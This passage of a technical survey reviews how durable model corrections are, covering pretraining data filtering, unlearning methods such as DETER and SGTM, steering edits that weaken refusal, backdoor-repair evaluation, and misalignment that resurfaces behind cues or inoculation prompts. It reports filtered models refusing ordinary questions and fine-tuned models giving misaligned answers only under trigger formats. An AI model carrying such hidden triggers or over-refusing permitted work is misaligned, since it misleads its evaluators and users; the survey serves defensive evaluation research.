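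O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms and that a stronger attack might recover more. They expect good training text to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models can vanish or reverse depending on how the same model's weights are represented. Slow recovery therefore does not prove that filtering removed the knowledge.

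### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only a few of its sentences are medical. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual medical tokens. In one version, called loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, also skips training on these tokens and replaces them in the input with a placeholder.

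The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured, using medical articles, how much training it took to undo each correction. For the largest model, document filtering took 1.5 times as much training to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as much, and removal took 13 times as much.

These margins grew with model size because the retraining needed for recovery, as a share of the original training, fell fastest with RMU. That share fell with every method as models got larger.

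### Unlearning while the model trains

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also use the documents that a filter discards. They pretrain a model on the filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they take one step that makes it worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on retained text)

DETER step: θ ← θ + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

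Here η is the size of an ordinary step and c sets the suppression strength. The extra steps increase computation by about 2% and memory use by roughly a third to a half.

The table shows results for models with about one billion weights. The first two columns give the increase in loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with a model trained on unfiltered text. The aim is to raise the medical loss without also raising the biology loss, which would be unintended damage. The last two columns give the amount of training needed for recovery on medical articles.

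| Method | Medical loss | Biology loss | Recovery tokens | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million | 1.00 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
| Document filtering with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

Before any recovery training, the model corrected with RMU performed worst at medicine, but DETER's correction took almost 14 times as much training to undo as RMU's. A corrected model's initial performance on the unwanted subject is therefore a poor guide to how much later training the correction will survive.

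Glarou and Jaggi isolated the effect of timing better by applying the same objective to the same medical documents either during pretraining or afterwards, in models with 521 million weights. The late version also included a penalty to protect the model's other abilities. The two versions had almost the same loss on general text, but recovering the medical knowledge took 13.53 times as much training with the early version as with filtering, and only 1.06 times as much with the late version. This is strong evidence for early intervention, at least for this objective and subject.

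Delaying the DETER steps until 60% of the way through pretraining made recovery take more training at all three model sizes tested, so starting as early as possible was not always best. At 521 million weights, the training needed for recovery rose from 13.53 to 16.01 times that for filtering, but the biology loss also rose, from +0.70 to +1.02. One possible explanation is that early in training, a network has not yet separated medicine from related subjects.

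### Why the studies seem to disagree about unlearning

RMU did worse than document filtering in Rathi and Radford's study but slightly better in Glarou and Jaggi's, probably because the two studies applied it to different models. Rathi and Radford treated unlearning as an alternative to filtering, so their RMU model had presumably learned medicine from unfiltered text. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered text. Their result shows that adding unlearning to filtering helps a little, by a factor of 1.34 to 1.47 depending on model size, but not that unlearning can replace filtering.

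The absolute numbers also seem hard to reconcile. Filtering withstood 300 million tokens of later training in the study by O'Brien and colleagues but only 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. The studies used different models and subjects, and they also measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked the model questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical articles. A model can get better at predicting articles by picking up vocabulary and style without learning many facts.

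Glarou and Jaggi's figures support this explanation. Before the recovery training, their filtered model with 521 million weights had a loss on correct answers to medical questions that was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. By the time it matched the unfiltered model on medical articles, the difference had grown to 1.54, so by this measure it had recovered none of the missing knowledge. The DETER model's difference had fallen from 5.33 to 2.32 when it matched the unfiltered model on the articles, so it had recovered some ability but was still further behind than the filtered model.

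Even with the factor of 20, the 2.09 million tokens were only about 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining. The share was about 0.017% for the smallest model, so undoing DETER did not take proportionally more training in larger models, even though its lead over filtering grew. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they do not claim that the trend continues for still larger models or for dangerous knowledge.

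### What prevention costs

A filter that misses few unwanted documents usually discards many useful ones. Glarou and Jaggi's filter caught 99% of the medical documents in a test set, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. It discarded 20% of all the text. A more balanced setting would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed 8–9% of documents in the main stage of training and just over 9% in the final stage. They found no loss of general ability on standard tests but warn that such tests may miss other effects.

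Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their token labels and found that even a small increase in label errors made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also made the study's models worse at everything else.

Performance drops most in subjects close to the targeted one. All four methods in the table above increased the loss on biology questions, with plain document filtering increasing it least. DETER did less damage to biology performance than RMU or token filtering in the largest model, but the most damage of the four methods in the smallest.

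Filtering also can't stop a model from using material supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the missing subject well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, so correction after training can block something that prevention doesn't. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The ability to use supplied material can be useful when a model's weights stay private, because its owner could give trusted users access to a database on the missing subject.

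Filtering might also make a model harder to control when the filtered subject comes up. Li and colleagues found that models trained on some toxic text were easier to correct later. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones, and found the opposite for token removal. Models trained that way refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. But after document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

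Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell a subject it was trained on from one it was not, but has more difficulty judging whether a text is toxic. The filtered models had trouble distinguishing between branches of medicine, so they might not be able to refuse questions about one branch while answering questions about another.

### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, offer a way to cope with poor labels. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and deletes it after training. In one experiment, it reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units per layer. The method treats three kinds of text differently:

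- Text that clearly concerns the subject updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that clearly does not concern it passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Text with an uncertain label updates all the weights in the ordinary way.

Once the reserved weights start to specialise, unlabelled text about the subject tends to update them more strongly than other text does. Deleting these weights therefore also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled documents about the subject.

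The team measured this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, without a label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

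With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document that the filter misses. Leakage with SGTM decreased as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much training was needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on biology.

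| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM's correction lasted as long as the strict filter's and preserved more knowledge of related subjects. But SGTM needed 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. Part of the correction's durability may come from the model being slightly weaker. In the later stages of recovery, the SGTM model behaved like a weakly filtered model of similar general ability.

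SGTM combines early and late intervention. Developers delete the reserved weights after training, but this works only because they prepared for it before training. They can also keep a copy with the reserved weights for trusted users, so one training run produces two models.

### Steering built into the weights

Developers can build some kinds of steering into a model's weights, much as they can with the P-ClArC projection. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested how well such edits survive ordinary fine-tuning. They edited five language models with 3 to 14 billion weights, in one case to weaken refusal of harmful requests and in the other to shorten answers. They then trained the edited models further on example answers or by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model that scores answers. The table gives averages over the five models.

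| Measure | Original | After the edit | Then trained on examples | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

If R is the refusal rate, the share of the edit's effect that survives is

(R_original − R_retrained) / (R_original − R_edited)

In Llama-3-8B, the edit cut the refusal rate from 98% to 4%. Training on examples then raised it to 45%, so 56% of the edit's effect survived. Across the five models, an average of 31% of the effect survived this training, and none survived in SOLAR-10.7B. After reinforcement learning, an average of 98% of the effect survived.

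The obvious explanation would be that training had reversed the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how much of the steering direction d had returned to the edited weights W:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_retrained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the direction is back at its original strength. The average was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02, even where refusal had fully returned. The models had evidently recovered the behaviour in some other way, which the researchers did not identify. Finding the edit intact in the weights therefore does not confirm that the correction still works, so an owner has to test the behaviour again after every round of training.

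Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two behaviours to the training data. About 0.1% of the examples showed a refusal, while few directly opposed short answers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the share of refusals. The two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning generally preserves such edits better.

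Owners who keep control of the weights can correct the model again after later training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that adding the original unlearning update to the weights again after fine-tuning restored some of its effect with little computation. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model but keeps the weights can do this too. Developers who publish their weights can't correct the copies others have downloaded, so durability matters most to them.

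### From knowledge to triggers and spurious cues

These results do not apply equally to every kind of artifact. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and other harmful content filtered out, and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn them only from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text.

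Planted triggers in image classifiers are closer to spurious cues. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested five methods for repairing a poisoned network. All five initially brought the attack's success rate down to a low level, but the trigger quickly started working again when the team briefly retrained the networks on data that included a few triggered images. For two of the leading methods, the average success rate rose to about 82% and 85%. Networks that had never learned the trigger stayed resistant after the same retraining.

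A late correction could also last. When the researchers repaired a poisoned network by fine-tuning it on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, later training did not bring back its response to the trigger. This repair had moved the weights further from those of the poisoned network than the other methods did. The method requires developers to know the exact trigger, which they rarely do after an attack. It is more likely to be practical for a visible cue such as the skin patch, because developers can paste patches into images of both classes.

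Later training can expose a network to a spurious cue far more often than a few triggered images would expose it to a trigger. An owner who updates a skin-lesion classifier will probably use new images from similar sources, and many of the benign ones may again contain patches. Because patches are easy to learn, even a network that never relied on them could start to do so. Prevention would last only if the owner also cleaned the new data.

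A successful repair is more likely to last if the new images contain no patches, because training on clean images can leave a network's response to patches unchanged. The repair could still fail, as circuit breaking did after fine-tuning on unrelated text. None of these studies retrained a classifier after correcting a natural spurious cue or tested whether the effect of preventative steering survives further training, so owners would have to check both themselves.

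## Measuring what a correction achieved and what it cost

A correction can leave the model relying on the artifact, and it can also damage something useful. One overall accuracy figure cannot separate these problems, because a gain on artifact samples can offset a loss on clean ones. Developers should therefore report five quantities, each for the model before and after the correction:

- accuracy on clean samples
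- accuracy on artifact samples, with the artifact in every class so that it no longer predicts the label
- reliance on the artifact, or how much the output changes when the artifact appears or disappears
- the change in accuracy for each class
- changes in behaviour that nobody set out to change, such as how often a language model refuses requests

### Accuracy and reliance

Pahde and colleagues measured the first three quantities on medical images. They inserted an artifact into one class of each dataset: a black microscope-like circle on skin images, a timestamp on endoscopy images, and extra brightness in chest X-rays. They trained and corrected the networks, then tested them on images without the artifact and on images that had it in every class. The table shows accuracy in percent.

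| Correction and test images | Skin | Endoscopy | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global suppression, clean images | 82 | 83 | 72 |
| Conditional suppression, clean images | 87 | 97 | 81 |
| Conditional suppression, artifact images | 60 | 92 | 76 |

Conditional suppression again did less harm to clean samples. But the corrected skin network was still 27 points less accurate when the circle was present, a gap that can't be seen from its clean accuracy of 87% alone. Part of the gap may be due to the circle covering some of the picture, which would make the task harder for any network.

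The team measured reliance by artifact relevance, which does not work for brightness because brightness has no location. They also used the TCAV score, the share of predictions that increase along the artifact's direction, and reported its distance from 0.5. That distance was 0.07 for skin, 0.11 for endoscopy and 0.30 for X-rays under both global and conditional suppression. By this measure, conditional suppression protected clean images without weakening the correction.

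The TCAV score measures how often the artifact raises a prediction, but not by how much. If the artifact strongly raised the prediction on half of the images and strongly lowered it on the other half, the score's distance from 0.5 would be zero. A more direct test is to paste the artifact into clean images and count how many predictions change, as Nauta and colleagues did with the skin patches.

### How an average hides a ruined class

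In this invented example, a network distinguishes ten classes, each with the same number of test images. Two repairs severely reduce accuracy on the tenth class. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Class | Before | After repair A | After repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine | 80 | 80 | 84 |
| Tenth | 80 | 44 | 44 |
| Average | 80.0 | 76.4 | 80.0 |

Repair A lowers the average by only 3.6 points because nine of the ten classes are unharmed. The same loss in one of 100 classes would lower it by 0.36 points. Repair B leaves the average unchanged because small gains in other classes cancel the loss.

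Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, express this as a formula. If R_c is the change in accuracy on class c and w_c is that class's share of the test images, then

change in overall accuracy = Σ w_c R_c

They define the preservation loss of a class as the accuracy it loses, or zero if it gains:

D_c = max(0, −R_c)

They report the largest D_c and the average D_c over the worst-affected fifth of classes. The average shows whether the damage extends beyond one class.

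The team tested six ways of repairing image classifiers with a planted trigger, using three kinds of trigger and three image collections. Each repair could use a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set. For each repair, the researchers chose the version with the highest overall accuracy among those that brought the attack's success rate to 10% or less. They examined individual classes only afterward, so the results show what a developer could miss by following the usual procedure.

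The table gives five of the results. ANP prunes units that are sensitive to small adversarial changes, D3 pushes the weights away from their poisoned values, and I-BAU trains the network to resist the most damaging triggers it can find. Fine-pruning removes units that clean images rarely activate, then fine-tunes the rest. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic sign images.

| Images and trigger | Repair | Attack success | Change in overall accuracy | Loss in worst class | Average loss in worst fifth |
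|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed patch | Fine-pruning | 2.2% | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, fixed patch | ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 | 52.0 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-100, slight warp | ANP | 2.3% | +2.2 | 16.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent | D3 | 0.05% | +0.7 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| GTSRB, image-dependent | I-BAU | 0.9% | +0.7 | 25.2 | 6.6 |

In 36 of the 48 combinations of images, trigger and repair, the attacker's target was not the worst-affected class in any repetition. The target is still worth checking, because weakening the trigger may also weaken the genuine evidence for that class, and it was the worst-affected class in both ANP examples. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes, so developers need to check every class again when they change methods.

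Some worst-class losses may be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair changes whether the network is right on 20 images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. The worst of the 100 classes would then appear to lose about 11 points by chance. The losses of 25 and 52 points are too large to explain this way, and D3's worst-class loss was between 24 and 26 points in all three repetitions. Developers can guard against false alarms by finding the worst class on half of the test images and measuring its loss on the other half.

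When the artifact is a spurious cue, developers should also split each class by whether the cue is present. If a rare group has only two images, however, they cannot tell whether a poor result there comes from the correction or from chance.

### Repairing a network that was never poisoned

Accuracy may fall after a repair because the repair removed the trigger, or because the procedure would harm any network. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) distinguish these two causes by training a twin for each poisoned network, with the same architecture, training schedule and random seed but correct, unaltered images. They apply the same repair to both networks. The accuracy the twin loses measures how much the procedure harms an unpoisoned network.

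The researchers did this with 11 pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the trigger was a fixed patch. Their software required some poisoned data, so the twins' data contained up to ten poisoned images, too few for the attack to work. The table also includes two repairs not described above. NAD uses a fine-tuned copy of the poisoned network to guide that network's training, and SAU is another method based on adversarial examples. All figures are percentage points.

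| Repair | Lost by poisoned network | Lost by twin | Repaired network's gap to untouched twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 3.07 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 4.16 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | 1.84 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | 3.45 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 8.56 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | 5.91 |

Fine-pruning slightly raises the poisoned network's accuracy but lowers that of its healthy counterpart by about one point. SAU and I-BAU lower the healthy network's accuracy more than the poisoned network's.

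Xu and colleagues warn against measuring the damage from removal by subtracting the twin's loss from the poisoned network's, because the poisoned networks started 2.06 points below their twins. A repair may recover some of that deficit while also doing damage, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The comparison with the untouched twin is more relevant to the choice between prevention and correction. Every repaired network was less accurate than the twin, which had never learned the trigger, by 1.8 to 8.6 points. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of prevention, because the twin was trained on correct versions of nearly all the poisoned images, while developers who delete those images would have less data.

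The accuracy loss from a repair also depends on how much clean data the repair uses. On networks without a trigger, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Published losses are therefore comparable only if the repairs used the same amount of clean data.

Incomplete training can make a repair look beneficial. In BackdoorBench, a standard software package for backdoor experiments, the default settings for three of the 16 attacks never lower the learning rate, so the networks finish training with lower accuracy than they could have reached. Fine-tuning then raises their accuracy whether or not they contain a trigger.

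Xu and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the learning-rate schedule. Three repairs raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under the original recipe for the warp trigger, but lowered it by 0.78 points when the recipe used a falling learning rate. The opposite change to the patch trigger's recipe turned an average loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. In Song and colleagues' main results, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose only with the warp or the image-dependent trigger. These are two of the three attacks with the faulty default, so some of those gains may have the same cause.

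The twin test can also show how much loss a method avoids by making its repair conditional. Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if it finds signs of a trigger. It raised a false alarm on five of the 11 twins, and those five lost an average of 2.71 points, while the other six lost nothing. When the researchers forced the repair on twins, the loss was 3.40 points.

Developers who repair a model as a precaution should take into account how likely it is to contain a trigger. If that probability is p, the expected cost is

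(1 − p) × loss of twin + p × loss of poisoned network

At p = 10%, this gives 0.2 points for fine-tuning and 5.5 for I-BAU. A table of losses on poisoned networks shows only p = 100%.

Training a twin requires knowing which images are poisoned. Developers who do not know this can instead use a clean network trained separately with the same recipe. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, this substitute was off by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points. For ANP, I-BAU and other methods whose results vary more between runs, the error was 1.58 to 6.79 points, so developers would need to average several networks. Developers who have only the finished model, without its data or recipe, cannot use either version of the test.

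### Behaviour nobody set out to change

Language models have no fixed list of classes to check, and a side effect appears only if the test includes prompts that elicit it. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of prompts, including ambiguous requests, programming problems, messages from upset users and requests that bordered on harmful. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to show more initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed nine.

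About 64% of the variation in these effects followed one pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. Measuring the length and detail of answers is therefore an easy first check. But safety-related behaviours followed different patterns in different model families, so developers need to test those behaviours directly in each model. Refusal, for example, shifted far more than the targeted trait in some of the preventative steering experiments.

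*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making two Gemma models express a chosen concept. It measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusal and truthfulness at a range of strengths. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. On prompts in other languages, the intended effect often remained, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. A correction that looks harmless on prompts like those used to develop it may therefore do more damage on other prompts. The study tested adding concepts instead of removing artifacts, so it does not show how large that damage would be for a correction.

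Correcting one habit can also strengthen another, as happened with shortcuts in images. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce answers that scored highly with a second model, the reward model. Reward models often give long answers higher scores, so the researchers subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty had caused the shift.

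Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere. Further training leads the model to write new kinds of answers, and the new problem may appear only in those. They recommend testing the answers the model writes after this training, and also tracking several other features, such as confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

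### Passing standard tests and still misbehaving

A model can also pass every standard test and misbehave only when a prompt resembles the bad data it was trained on. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After that, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same prompts.

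The remaining misbehaviour was concentrated in two of the eight questions. An average of 0.41% is also easy to miss, since a test of 100 answers would contain no misaligned ones about two-thirds of the time.

Preventive measures can also leave a hidden problem. When Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversations from the start, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With 20% insecure code in the mix, the Python instruction raised this to 22.3%. That is far more than remained after the corrective training, but the two experiments used different proportions and orders of good and bad data, so they do not show that late correction is better.

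Inoculation prompting also left triggers that could bring the unwanted behavior back. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When test prompts included the formatting instruction used in those 90 examples, the model trained without inoculation said its name was Hitler in 31% of its answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this, but adding the same instruction to the test prompts raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

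Repeating the training instruction was less likely to trigger misalignment when a model had been trained on its own answers. GPT-4.1, inoculated this way against giving false answers to trivia questions, gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the test repeated the instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless or opposite versions of the instruction no longer triggered any misalignment. This training did not help every model, however. The researchers did not test preventative steering, so it is unclear whether it leaves similar triggers.

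*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains this behaviour as a spurious correlation. In a dataset of bad medical advice, descriptions of medical situations appear only with harmful answers, much as the skin patches appear only with benign lesions. Adding ordinary safe examples does not remove the correlation, because none of them combines a medical situation with a good answer.

To break it, they copied half of the safe examples and added a sentence about the user's situation, taken from a random training prompt. They didn't change the good answers or the total number of safe examples. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, with and without a sentence that resembled the training data.

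| Bad advice in training | Ordinary safe examples: no cue / cue | With copied sentences: no cue / cue |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.9 / 18.9 | 1.2 / 2.6 |
| Legal | 2.9 / 41.9 | 1.7 / 6.1 |
| Medical | 5.6 / 58.2 | 6.0 / 12.8 |

Tests without the cue would have shown almost no difference between the two treatments. They would also have missed most of the harm that remained after using ordinary safe examples, a method that did well in the earlier comparison by Kaczér and colleagues.

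Sentences from everyday conversations also gave about three quarters of the improvement, so developers can reduce the problem without knowing the exact cue. But the method only stops the harm from spreading beyond the training domain, where the models still gave harmful answers more than 90% of the time when asked for advice. Mai and Kaczér also caution that a low rate under their chosen cues does not rule out other triggers.

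Developers cannot test every possible prompt, but they can use the model's activations to choose which ones to test. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The smaller of their two models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no standing instruction and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the activations just before each answer with the average activations on the inoculated training examples. Prompts with more similar activations tended to bring back more misalignment.

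For this model, the rank correlation with misalignment was 0.89 for similarity in activations, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompts' meaning. Developers could therefore rank many candidate prompts by their activations and test the highest-ranked ones first. This requires access to the model's activations and training prompts, and Kwon and colleagues tested it on only two behaviours in one model family.

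### A checklist

Developers should also run the relevant tests on the uncorrected model, so that they do not blame the correction for faults that were already there.

| Test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Measure accuracy on clean samples | The correction damages inputs that never needed it |
| Put the artifact into samples of every class and check for the right answer | The artifact still misleads the model, or the correction blocks the attacker's answer without restoring the right one |
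| Compare predictions for the same input with and without the artifact | The model still relies on the artifact, but gains and losses cancel out in the accuracy |
| Count how often the model predicts each class | The model gives nearly every input the same answer |
| Measure the change for each class, with and without the artifact | A good average hides a ruined class or group |
| Count the samples in the smallest group before choosing settings | A poor correction wins by luck |
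| Apply the same procedure to a model that never learned the artifact | The procedure harms healthy models, or a gain comes from finishing incomplete training |
| Repeat the correction with a random direction or randomly chosen samples | The effect comes from changing the model or data at all, not from targeting the artifact |
| Test other known shortcuts and habits, using the corrected model's own answers where it writes text | The model has replaced one artifact with another |
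| Test refusal of both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them | The model has become less safe or refuses too much |
| Use prompts that resemble the bad training data, repeat the inoculation prompt or reverse its meaning | The misbehaviour remains behind a cue |
| Test again after every round of further training | The artifact has returned |
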